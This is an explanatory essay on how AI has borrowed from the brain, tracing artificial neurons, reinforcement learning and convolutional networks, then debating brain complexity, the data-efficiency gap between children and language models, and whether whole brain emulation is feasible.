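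Compaq's lawyers therefore kept the programmer who read IBM's code apart from the one who wrote Compaq's. In Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion says that IBM's code was "like reading hieroglyphics" and that the first programmer wrote a specification of what it did. The second programmer, who had never seen the code, wrote a new program from the specification. Engineers call this a clean-room design. In Marr's terms, the first programmer reverse-engineered a statement of the problem from IBM's procedure, and the second invented a new procedure to solve it.

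Internet History Podcast says the Compaq team finished in nine months. PBS says the reverse engineering took 15 senior programmers several months and cost $1 million, so Canion's two programmers must have had plenty of help, perhaps with testing. The specification had to be exact, because a program written for the IBM PC might depend on any detail of what the BIOS did. Several larger companies sold computers that ran most, but not all, IBM PC software. Canion thought they had stopped there because going further was hard and slow.

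Other companies used the same method. The Computer History Museum credits Columbia with the first IBM PC clone, which also had a clean-room BIOS. By May 1984 Phoenix Technologies had produced a clean-room BIOS to license to other manufacturers, according to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*. New companies could then buy the BIOS, the last difficult part, along with the other parts.

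IBM had taken about a year to develop the PC, so Compaq was not much faster. The main advantage of copying was that people were already writing software for the IBM PC, and Compaq's customers could use it. Canion said Compaq wanted access to this software, not to copy the computer for its own sake. A better BIOS would have been useless to Compaq if it couldn't run the programs. The makers of cochlear implants were in a similar position, since their device had to suit a nerve they hadn't designed.

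Both projects were quick because the copiers shared tools and conventions with the original makers. Compaq's reader could look up what each instruction in IBM's code did, because Intel published that information. Tupolev's team could see where each part ended because the parts were riveted and bolted together. Neuroscientists have no manual for the brain and no supplier for its parts. Someone who wants to rebuild it in silicon would have to find a substitute for every component, as Tupolev's team had to do for the aluminium sheet.

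### One principle or millions?

Cannell replied to the list of devices that aeroplanes use just lift, one simple principle of the many in a bird. He argued that engineers had already done the same with the brain when they invented the computer. Human beings were the original computers, and the machines greatly magnified a single principle, abstract computation. But Cannell thought intelligence needed "millions" of principles, so the fair comparison for general AI was a complete robotic bird.

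The writer who had listed the devices, probably Tyler, replied with a link to a one-line definition of intelligence by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and said it looked like "the intellectual equivalent of 'lift'". The line defines AIXI, an imaginary agent that makes the best possible use of its experience:

a(k) = arg max_a(k) Σ_e(k) … max_a(m) Σ_e(m) [r(k) + … + r(m)] × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

In this formula, a(k) is the action the agent takes at step k, and m is the last step it plans for. Each e is something it might observe, including a reward r. The last sum covers every computer program q that would produce those observations in response to the agent's actions, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. AIXI treats each program as a theory of the world and gives shorter ones more weight. It picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will also choose well later.

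Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one 10 digits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the shorter one counts four times as much, and the agent assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the shorter program is right, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives nothing. If the longer one is right, the left door gives nothing and the right door gives 3. The expected rewards are 0.8 for the left door and 0.6 for the right, so the agent goes left.

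Cannell conceded that intelligence has a compact description in the limit, and said he should have written "practical intelligence". AIXI can't be computed, because there is no general method for telling which programs will ever finish. Limiting the programs makes AIXI computable but hardly more practical. A program of 100 binary digits is only as long as a dozen letters of text, but there are about 1.27 × 10^30 such programs. A computer that ran a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to run them all once.

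AIXI is less useful to designers than the lift equation because it describes ideal behaviour without showing which shortcuts a real machine should take. Another LessWrong commenter compared it to Alan Turing's imaginary computer with an infinite tape, which is a long way from a supercomputer. Researchers have built rough approximations of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man, but the commenter who mentioned such approximations didn't think they were a good path to general AI.

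The list's writer gave a better reply to the robotic bird example by pointing out that aeroplanes are complicated too, so a complicated machine needn't come from reverse engineering. If intelligence needs many principles, inventors have more to search through, so a working example could save them more trials, but it would also be harder to understand. If a machine can learn some of the principles for itself, its designers don't have to find them all, whether through invention or reverse engineering.

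### What AI took from the brain

AI's history is a better test of the argument than bombers are, because the working model is the brain. AI's earliest borrowing from the brain is also the clearest. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* recounts that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts were trying to describe the nervous system in 1943 when they proposed that a neuron is a logic device, either on or off. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if it switches on only when both inputs are on, and "or" if one input is enough. A network of such units can perform calculations.

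This idea came from brain science, and engineers made good use of it in computing even though it was largely wrong about the brain. The historian Matthew Cobb calls it "complete rubbish" as a description of how nervous systems are wired. For example, maggots have a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the more the body stretches, so it isn't simply on or off.

Researchers next borrowed an idea about learning. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that pathways in the brain get stronger with use. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which the US Navy unveiled in 1958, learned by changing the strengths of its connections according to whether its predictions were right.

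Image recognition provides the best evidence that a working model helps invention. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found that signals pass through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex features. Their work inspired convolutional networks, in which early layers detect edges and later layers combine them into larger shapes, such as ears or faces. Each detector is a small grid of weights that the network applies across the whole image. On an image of 28 × 28 pixels, a 5 × 5 detector fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions and needs 25 weights. If each of the 576 outputs had its own weight for every pixel, the network would have to learn 451,584 weights. DiCarlo and Yamakawa hope for this kind of reduction.

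Some of the ideas behind convolutional networks came from outside neuroscience, though. The mathematician Oliver Selfridge proposed layers of feature detectors shortly before Hubel and Wiesel found something similar in cats. The units of a convolutional network also share one set of weights, which neurons in different parts of the visual cortex can't do. Engineers made the units share weights because an edge looks the same wherever it appears in a picture.

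The borrowing took decades to produce a breakthrough. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network that nearly halved the best previous error rate on a very difficult image recognition test, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). Zador and colleagues suggest that the delay might have occurred because neuroscience and AI have different aims. DiCarlo attributes the breakthrough to both science and engineering, including work on networks whose responses resembled those measured in brains. But the 2012 network learned from labelled photographs, not brain recordings, and researchers had to wait for computers fast enough to train it.

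Reward learning travelled by a longer route. Psychologists had studied how animals learn to expect food after a signal, and in the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned similar ideas into algorithms. One of these algorithms learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened. Leaving out a factor that makes later rewards count for less, the difference is

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

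where r is the reward that has just arrived, V(now) is the future reward the learner was expecting a moment ago, and V(next) is what it expects from here on.

Suppose a light always comes on before a drink of juice worth 1. At first the learner expects nothing, so the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the learner adds half of each error to the value of the light, that value rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, approaching 1. By then the juice causes almost no error, because the learner expects it. The error now comes when the light unexpectedly appears, and is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

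In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found the same pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Later they fired at the cue that preceded the juice instead, and paused if the juice didn't come. Theorists recognised the pattern because they already had the equation. The idea had gone from animal psychology to AI and then to neuroscience. Yamakawa now uses the idea to interpret part of the brain, by matching the dopamine signal to the error in the algorithm, and hopes that programmers will build software from the resulting diagram.

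Backpropagation, which trains nearly all modern neural networks, draws very little on how the brain works. It uses calculus to find how much each weight contributed to an error. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, so an input of 1 gives 6, but the right answer is 5. Raising the first weight slightly would raise the output by three times as much, and raising the second would raise it by twice as much. Backpropagation calculates these numbers for every weight in one pass from the output back to the input, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Hinton and colleagues made it widely known in 1986. Neuroscientists have since looked for something in the brain that could do the same job, so the idea has mainly passed from machine learning to neuroscience.

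Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017. For each word, a mechanism called attention takes a weighted average of information from the other words, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Zador and colleagues say that the brain's attention loosely inspired such networks, but the designers chose this calculation partly because it lets computer chips process all the words in a passage at once. They removed the loops that earlier language networks had used to carry information from one word to the next. Brains are full of loops, so the transformer was less like the brain in this respect than the networks before it.

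A modern language model therefore combines artificial neurons from brain science, a training method from calculus, and an architecture from engineering, usually with some reward learning. The brain's contributions were early and very general, which fits the example of the million designs, where the first readings are the most useful. We can't tell from history whether engineers would have thought of artificial neurons without brains to look at.

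### Going back to the brain

Zador and colleagues acknowledge that the neuroscience AI still uses is often decades old. They call this a missed opportunity and want to train more people in both fields. A less hopeful explanation is that AI researchers first took the useful ideas that were easy to extract and found the rest too hard.

Some earlier arguments for returning to the brain are weaker now. In 2018 DiCarlo wrote that no AI could use language to communicate, write poetry to express how it felt or create mathematics, and he proposed reverse engineering as the way forward. AI systems now write poetry and prove important theorems, and researchers didn't first have to discover how brains do either. Lake and colleagues argued in 2016 that to learn and think like people, machines would need abilities that children have early in life, such as an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's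 minds. They described AI that ignores the brain as "perfectly reasonable", and expected reverse engineering to remain useful as long as natural intelligence was the best example available. In some subjects, the best example is now a machine.

The case for using the brain as a model is stronger for energy efficiency. Zador and colleagues report that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A brain running on 20 watts would take about 5,700 years to use that much. They attribute the brain's efficiency partly to its neurons, which send brief pulses and are inactive most of the time. However, the neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov told Quanta Magazine that researchers still disagree about what to compare. GPT-3 started with random weights, whereas a baby starts with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of that evolution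 to count as training.

Some researchers are now adding biological details to artificial networks. Srikanth Ramaswamy's team reported in 2024 that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. The team has also proposed that signals modelled on neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions, could help networks keep learning new things. Mattia Gazzola's group goes further and connects living neurons to artificial components.

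Other researchers accept that AI may work differently from the brain. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist, describes AI as a way of "discovering new routes to intelligence", and *When Planes Fly Better Than Birds* uses the aeroplane as an analogy to discuss whether designs unlike the human mind might be more efficient or powerful. Even Ramaswamy doesn't want to copy everything, because each extra detail takes more computing power, and he says researchers need to find the level of detail that is useful. So far they have looked for it by adding a feature to a network and testing whether it learns better, although studying the brain was supposed to help them avoid this kind of trial and error.

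## Does the brain's complexity show that intelligence is hard to build?

Nobody knows how much of the brain's detail matters for intelligence, which many people find discouraging. The brain is extremely intricate, neuroscientists understand only parts of it, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, so a machine that can match it must be a long way off.

A friend of Kokotajlo's raised this kind of objection after reading a draft of the 2021 essay on birds and planes. The friend pointed out that artificial networks learn by backpropagation, whereas brains seem to do something closer to what Hebb described. A map of the neurons and the strengths of their connections might miss computation that depends on chemistry inside the cells, or on glia, the brain's other main type of cell. Brains can also reassign regions after an injury. Kokotajlo printed this list next to one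 that a sceptic might have written about flying machines in the late 1800s: birds flap, tiny eddies between their feathers might be important, and they can grow new feathers. Engineers built aeroplanes without reproducing any of this.

### Why the brain would be intricate anyway

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Kokotajlo argues that even if building it took only a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, "my brain would still look the way it does". He gives five reasons.

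Evolved things are usually hard to understand, even when something simple would do the same job for human purposes. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, make its owner less mobile and be very difficult to give birth to, so natural selection favoured mechanisms that got more out of a small brain. Our ancestors also couldn't spend ten times as long learning, because animals with long childhoods have more chances to be eaten. Instincts reduced the time they needed to learn. Selection was already working on millions of animals over millions of generations, so the search for clever refinements required no extra resources. An intelligent animal with no inborn drives might not reproduce, so much of the brain's complexity might be there to give it suitable goals rather than to make it clever.

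The last reason is the most speculative. The two about size and childhood are the most convincing, because engineers don't face those limits. A company can make a network as large as it can afford, and the network doesn't have to survive predators while it learns.

Kokotajlo concludes that a sceptic who names a property of the brain that AI lacks must also show that transformative AI probably needs the property, and that engineers won't find it soon after they can train a network as big as a brain for as long as a human lifetime. This is harder to show than it sounds, because engineers can use computers to search for the property, borrow it from biology, or make the problem easier with even bigger networks.

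### Evidence that leaves the odds unchanged

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the objection clearer:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the second is true)

Someone might see a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that a crude design is enough for human-level intelligence. How much the human brain's intricacy should change that estimate depends on how likely an intricate brain was in each case. If it was 95% likely either way, the probability stays at 25%. If it was 80% likely when a crude design is enough and certain when it isn't, the odds become 0.8 to 3, and the probability falls only to 21%.

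The sceptic has to believe that brains would probably have been simple if simple brains could do the job, or the probability of the first hypothesis won't change much. If an intricate brain was only 10% likely under that hypothesis, its probability falls to about 3%. Kokotajlo's five reasons are meant to show that 10% is much too low.

The brain's complications aren't independent pieces of evidence. Once people know that the brain is an evolved organ under pressure to be small and efficient, one more strange mechanism should hardly surprise them. A long list of complications therefore lowers the probability less than multiplying their ratios would suggest. Ten independent complications, each with a ratio of 0.8, would multiply the odds by 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and bring the probability down to 3.5%.

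The argument removes a reason for pessimism but doesn't justify optimism, so someone who started with a probability of 1% should keep it. Kokotajlo's own optimism comes partly from the history of flight.

### A rhythm in one line of code

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain might work, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He claimed that if a circuit in the brain does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, and then write ordinary code that does the same. In his view, the useful part of the circuit's behaviour can't be hopelessly complicated, even if the mechanism that produces it is.

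Byrnes's example is the small cluster of neurons that drives a lobster's stomach. Biologists have mapped its connections and studied it for decades, but still can't fully explain how it works. But the cluster produces a rhythm, and Byrnes says a programmer who needs one can write it "in one line of Python". The function sin(2πt), for instance, rises and falls once a second if t is the time in seconds. This wouldn't be enough for a lobster, whose stomach muscles have to contract in the right order, but it is enough for a machine that only needs a rhythm.

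Byrnes expects the brain's mechanisms to be complicated because every physical part has side effects that natural selection can exploit. The branches of a neuron, for example, are also tiny springs. Thompson's evolved circuit seemed to exploit side effects of its power supply. Byrnes expects the mechanisms' functions to be simple because animals survive by using regularities in their surroundings, which people can usually describe.

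He is most confident about the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He thinks it is a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, predicts what will happen and chooses actions that bring rewards. He is much less confident about instincts, which he places mainly in the brainstem and hypothalamus, deeper parts of the brain. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 others. It would have survived because it helped slightly more often, but nobody could neatly describe what it computes.

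This leads Byrnes to the odd conclusion that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. Any detail of the worm might be an accident or might help in an emergency that occurs once in five generations. With human intelligence, researchers at least know which abilities they are looking for, such as holding a conversation or inventing new technology. Byrnes thinks some neuroscientists expect their work to take centuries because they want to explain every calculation and how the cells carry it out.

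The claim is more doubtful when applied to what a brain has learned. Recognising a friend's face is useful, but programmers never managed to write clear rules for it that worked well. Instead, they trained neural networks, whose weights are about as hard to interpret as neurons. Byrnes's argument still holds if the learning procedure is simple and the complexity comes from what it learns. But then the answer depends on whether engineers already have a good enough learning procedure, and on one measure theirs looks much worse than the brain's.

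### A hundred million words

People learn from far less data than AI does. Kokotajlo used this as a test case for what a good argument from the brain would look like. It isn't enough to say that a person who learned as inefficiently as an AI would be severely disabled, because a bird that used energy as inefficiently as an aeroplane would also struggle to survive, yet aeroplanes work well.

The better argument, which Kokotajlo based on one by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, has two parts. First, transformative AI would have to do things like run companies, lead armies and design chips. A slow learner would make many expensive mistakes in these jobs, and its skills might be out of date by the time it learned them. Second, researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn from less data. Larger networks need less, but the trend suggests that they will still need more than people do even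 after growing by a few orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but didn't accept it. He had made up some of its claims for illustration, and suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about energy efficiency or the control of aircraft.

Language models are trained on far more words than children hear. Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 or 40 million by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). Estimates for older ages are rougher. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates 100 million to a billion words by the age of 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites a figure of 350 million by college age. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale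 Language Models* (2026) puts the figure for many current language models at 1 to 10 trillion words.

These totals exaggerate the difference in one way, because a large language model learns several languages, law, medicine and programming, and a small child doesn't. Researchers can make a fairer comparison by training small models on as many words as a child hears. A common test gives a model pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Guessing scores 50%. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026), the best such model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. People's combined judgements score 96%. Children seem to process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words, so they are still ahead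 of the models. But models evidently don't need trillions of words to learn most of the grammar in this test.

Children also get better at learning as they grow. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank measured this change in 1,841 children, using lists of words their parents had heard them say. In his model, a child's odds of using a word are proportional to age raised to a power, κ (kappa). Each word the child hears counts equally if κ is 1, but words heard later count for more if κ is higher.

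The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a child has a 20% chance of using some word at 20 months. By 24 months, the child is 1.2 times as old. If κ were 1, the chance would rise only to 23%. If κ were 10.6, the odds would be multiplied by 1.2^10.6, or about 6.9, and the chance would rise to 63%. When Frank trained language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the models' κ stayed close to 1.

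The children's learning may seem to accelerate partly because they learn to speak more clearly, since the lists recorded only words that children said. Frank's other explanations are that children remember more and recognise words faster as they mature, and that they use the language they already know to work out new words. Language models don't mature, but large ones can learn a new word or notation from a few examples in a prompt. They usually acquire this ability only after training on far more words than any child hears.

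### How much of the gap is real?

*Baby Scale* (2026) suggests that the gap has several causes, including the models' design, training and data. In June 2026 Samuel Knoche tried to separate the causes in a LessWrong post, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, and argued that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and known engineering choices. The same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the usual excuses don't explain it. Patel estimated that people hear and read about 200 million words by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), which is 50,000 to a million times as many.

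Knoche's first explanation is that people start a new task with a lot of relevant experience. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of moving around and watching the world. In a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects so that players couldn't guess what each one did, players took more than 20 minutes.

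Byrnes agreed in the comments that it was unfair to compare a teenager's driving practice with all of a company's driving data. But he said nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Knoche conceded that a few ideas were still missing. He gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still several hundred times as much practice as the teenager needs.

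Evolution might have supplied some of the missing experience. Patel replies that the human genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold a trained network, since the leading models take up terabytes. The genome is actually only about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and each takes two bits to encode one of four possibilities. Evolution could still have provided a good learning procedure and useful drives such as curiosity, which take much less space than a trained network.

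Children also see, hear and touch things while they are learning to talk. Knoche estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second. Over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before age 12, this comes to 2.4 × 10^15 bits, about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. By this measure, the child has more data than the language model. But Byrnes and Patel both point out that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as anyone else. Many deaf people who sign and read also take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is the best evidence against the idea that rich sensory data explains most of the gap.

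The brain's size is another possible explanation. It has about 150 trillion connections, roughly 15 times the number of weights that Knoche assumes for one of the largest models, and larger networks need less data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for how well language models predict text:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the model's average error, N is its number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and A and B are constants. If a company divides its computing power between size and data as efficiently as possible, the error from limited size is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 0.82, times the error from limited data. An infinitely large model would have no error from limited size. The error from limited data could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without increasing the total, so the company could train on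 less data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size can't explain a gap of many thousands. His figure applies only to models that balance size and data most efficiently, but companies often train smaller models on extra text because they are cheaper to run. If limited size caused twice as much error as limited data in such a model, an infinitely large model could match it with about one-fiftieth of the data. That reduction is still far too small to explain the gap. However, the formula comes from ordinary language models and may not apply to brains.

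Knoche also thinks that machines could learn more from each experience by imagining what would happen next. EfficientZero V2, a system from 2024, learns a model of a video game and plans with it. After the equivalent of two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat a human benchmark on 15 of them. On Private Eye, which requires a lot of exploration and rarely rewards players, it scored 100, while the benchmark was about 70,000. Byrnes objected that imagined practice should count as practice. People who play chess in their heads aren't paying much attention to anything else, so they give up real experience to do it.

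Companies have had little reason to use text sparingly while there was plenty of it. Knoche reports that they could train a model on the same text up to four times and it would learn almost as much as from new text. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had. Adding these documents to its training produced up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have. Like planning in an imagined game, this took more computing power. Knoche therefore expects data efficiency to take a lot of computing power, whereas Byrnes has guessed that a machine with the right algorithm could learn everything it needed on a single gaming graphics card.

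The brain's learning rule may not help much in building intelligence. Neuroscientists don't know what it is, and the alternatives to backpropagation that look more biologically realistic haven't done better on modern chips. Knoche suggests this is because these alternatives are adapted to slow, noisy cells that can communicate only with their neighbours.

Knoche has shown that the most dramatic comparisons are unfair. But nobody has combined the known methods in one general system, so Knoche has not shown that they would close most of the gap. Byrnes and Patel argue more convincingly that an important difference remains.

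### Does a machine need to learn like a person?

Even a real gap matters only if it stops machines from doing what people want. Patel acknowledged in June that AI companies can tolerate extremely wasteful training. A person who had to read every public program on the internet before getting a job as a programmer would never start work, but a company has to train its model only once and can then use it in billions of conversations. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the optimists' view that what matters is how quickly a model learns within a conversation, and that this has been improving.

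Events since then have favoured the optimists on research. Kokotajlo's improved argument included writing papers on AI theory among the jobs that would need humanlike data efficiency. By November 2026, an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours, and Anthropic had reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. Models did this without learning as efficiently as people do. Patel cites both results in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), where he predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

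But Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, also says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor, and people master unfamiliar video games much faster than any AI. An AI that learns inefficiently can still do well at mathematics because a computer can easily check millions of attempts. Attempts at running a company can't be checked that way, so Kokotajlo's argument may still hold for that task.

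It is also unclear how soon engineers will find a more efficient learning method for models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These figures measure computing power, not how much data a model needs, but they suggest that recent progress has come more from better data than from better learning methods.

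Some researchers have left leading AI companies because they think language models lack something basic that human minds have. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that their alternatives include models of the physical world and systems that learn purely from reward. Patel thinks AI may find what is missing before these researchers do. He expects machines that are good at research to improve how machines learn, in which case engineers could get humanlike data efficiency without learning how the brain achieves it.

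## Can a brain be copied without being understood?

A copied brain would learn as efficiently as the original, even if no one understood how it learned. This makes whole brain emulation attractive to people who expect science to take a very long time to explain thought. They propose to scan a brain's wiring, work out how each type of cell responds to its inputs, and run the result on a computer.

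In Horgan's Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Robin Hanson lists three requirements for copying a brain: cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how every kind of brain cell processes signals. To make the copy, nobody would have to explain why those cells, connected as they are, produce a person who can plan a holiday.

### Old software on a new machine

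Hanson compares copying a brain to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer could watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same. The programmer could also write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and then run the old program unchanged.

Suppose the old computer has only three instructions. A 1 means "put the next number in the store", a 2 means "add the next number to the store", and a 3 means "show what is in the store". An emulator needs only these three rules. Given the program 1, 7, 2, 5, 3, it displays 12. It would run a program of a million numbers equally well, even if the person who wrote the emulator had no idea what the program was for. It also doesn't have to simulate most of the old machine's physics. As Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* explains, a Nintendo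 emulator has to reproduce the console's operations on bits, but not its original circuits.

In a brain, the cells supply the rules, and the wiring and the strengths of the connections make up the program. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which the Future of Humanity Institute published in 2008, writes such rules in a general form:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x is the system's state at a given moment, I is its input and O is its output. For example, a cell might keep half of its previous state, add its input, and fire when the total reaches 10. If it starts at 0 and receives 6 at every step, its state will be 6, then 9, then 10.5, so it will fire on the third step. A researcher could discover this rule by testing cells of the same type, without knowing what they contribute to thought. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes this as understanding the language a program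 is written in but not the program.

### Why most of the detail might not matter

Real cells are much more complicated than this one, and a model that had to follow every molecule would be far too slow to be practical. Hanson expects simpler rules because of signal decoupling, which he described in *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011).

The argument starts from the premise that the brain's function is to process signals, because natural selection favoured brains that turned sights, sounds and other inputs into useful actions. Any signal processor has far more physical detail than its signals do. For example, a wire that carries a one or a zero contains a vast number of jiggling atoms. If those atoms could easily change the signal, the device would give different answers whenever it warmed up or somebody knocked it. So a working signal processor must shield its signals from nearly everything else.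 Hanson allows an exception for devices that use random noise, but considers it rare. Copying a brain therefore requires identifying only the variables that carry signals, and how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

As evidence, Hanson points out that brains keep working after a blow to the side of the head or when affected by unusual chemicals. Some drugs interfere with neurotransmitters, the chemicals neurons use to signal each other, yet people on moderate doses can still do most of what most jobs require. Hanson also cites artificial ears. He wants to know whether emulations could replace human workers, and he thinks the equivalent of a mildly drugged person would be good enough, so he doesn't require perfect copies.

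The drugs are a useful comparison because a drug disturbs every cell that has the right receptor, much as a mistake in the model of one cell type would affect every cell of that type. But the evidence covers only some kinds of disturbance. Selection could shield brains from blows, fevers and strange plants because our ancestors encountered them. There was no selection for surviving the loss of something that was always there, such as a hormone or a slow chemical reaction inside the brain's cells. A model that leaves one of these out puts the brain in a condition that no ancestor survived. Thompson's evolved circuit similarly depended on physical quirks of the one patch of chip where it evolved, because those quirks never changed.

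Decoupling also doesn't show how many variables carry signals. Hanson is confident they are a tiny fraction of the brain's physical variables, but admits he doesn't know the number.

Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar assumption, which they call scale separation, in the Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap. They assume that at some level of detail, a system's behavior doesn't depend on exactly what happens at finer levels. Computers have this property because their logic doesn't depend on the exact currents, but turbulent water lacks it because small eddies can change large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say that if brains have no suitable level, whole brain emulation is infeasible. They also cite evidence that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision.

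In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants thought an emulation would have to include at least the firing of individual neurons and the changing state of their connections. It might also need the voltages and chemical concentrations inside cells. Two participants were more optimistic, and two thought early emulations might have to track the states and positions of groups of proteins. Emulating the brain at a finer level of detail generally requires less understanding, because basic physics is better known than the functions of brain regions, but it takes much more computing power.

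### A designer that left no manual

In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, the journalist Timothy Lee rejects the emulator analogy. He argues that people can emulate a computer only because its designers wrote a specification of exactly which details matter. The brain evolved without one, so anyone who models it has to guess what to leave out. Lee expects the resulting small errors to grow until the whole model goes wrong, as they do in weather forecasts. He uses "emulation" only for exact copies of designed machines, a narrower meaning than Sandberg and Bostrom's.

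Hanson replied that brains did have a designer, natural selection, which shaped them over millions of years to perform particular functions. Nothing selected the weather to process signals, so we have no reason to expect it to keep signals separate from everything else.

This reply counts against the claim that brains are just like weather, but it doesn't provide the missing specification. As Lee pointed out, human engineers want machines that are easy to reason about, but natural selection doesn't favor that trait. Selection can make a brain reliable without making its cells easy to describe. A cell might be perfectly shielded from outside disturbances and still have a thousand internal variables that determine when it fires.

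Specifications are also less complete than Lee suggests. Some games for old home computers use instructions that the processor's manufacturer never documented, so an emulator built strictly from the manual can't run those games. Emulator developers discover this when a game crashes or draws the wrong picture, and they can fix the problem because they know what the game is supposed to look like.

The weather is also a poor example because a copied brain doesn't have to forecast what the original will do. If an error of one part in a billion doubles every second, after 30 seconds it will be as large as the thing being modelled, so a forecast for the next minute is worthless. But even two identical copies of a person would drift apart as soon as one of them heard a cough. Several of Lee's readers made this objection, and one noted that weather models already produce realistic weather, even when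 their forecasts are wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly suggest that if a model's errors were smaller than the brain's own random noise, its behaviour would be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. Lee later conceded that people had largely good reasons for disliking the example.

### Proteins

Lee then used protein folding as his example instead of the weather. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. By 2011 biologists could read the order of the amino acids and knew a great deal about their chemistry, but simulating how they fold took an enormous amount of computing. Lee noted that computer scientists believe the general folding problem is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the chains get longer. He concluded that even if we understood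 neurons completely, simulating 100 billion of them might still be impractical.

One of Lee's readers replied that nature doesn't solve the hardest cases either. Cells fold the proteins they need by ordinary physical processes, and the brain produces thought in real time. Neither is likely to be doing a calculation that would take longer than the age of the universe. Reproducing so many simultaneous physical events on a different machine could still take an enormous amount of computing power, which is enough to support a weaker version of Lee's argument.

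AlphaFold 2, which proved Lee's forecast about protein shapes wrong in 2020, avoided most of this computation. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had already worked out in laboratories. It also compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they are probably close to each other in the folded shape, because a change in one has to suit the other. AlphaFold uses these clues to predict the final shape without simulating the chain's movements as it folds.

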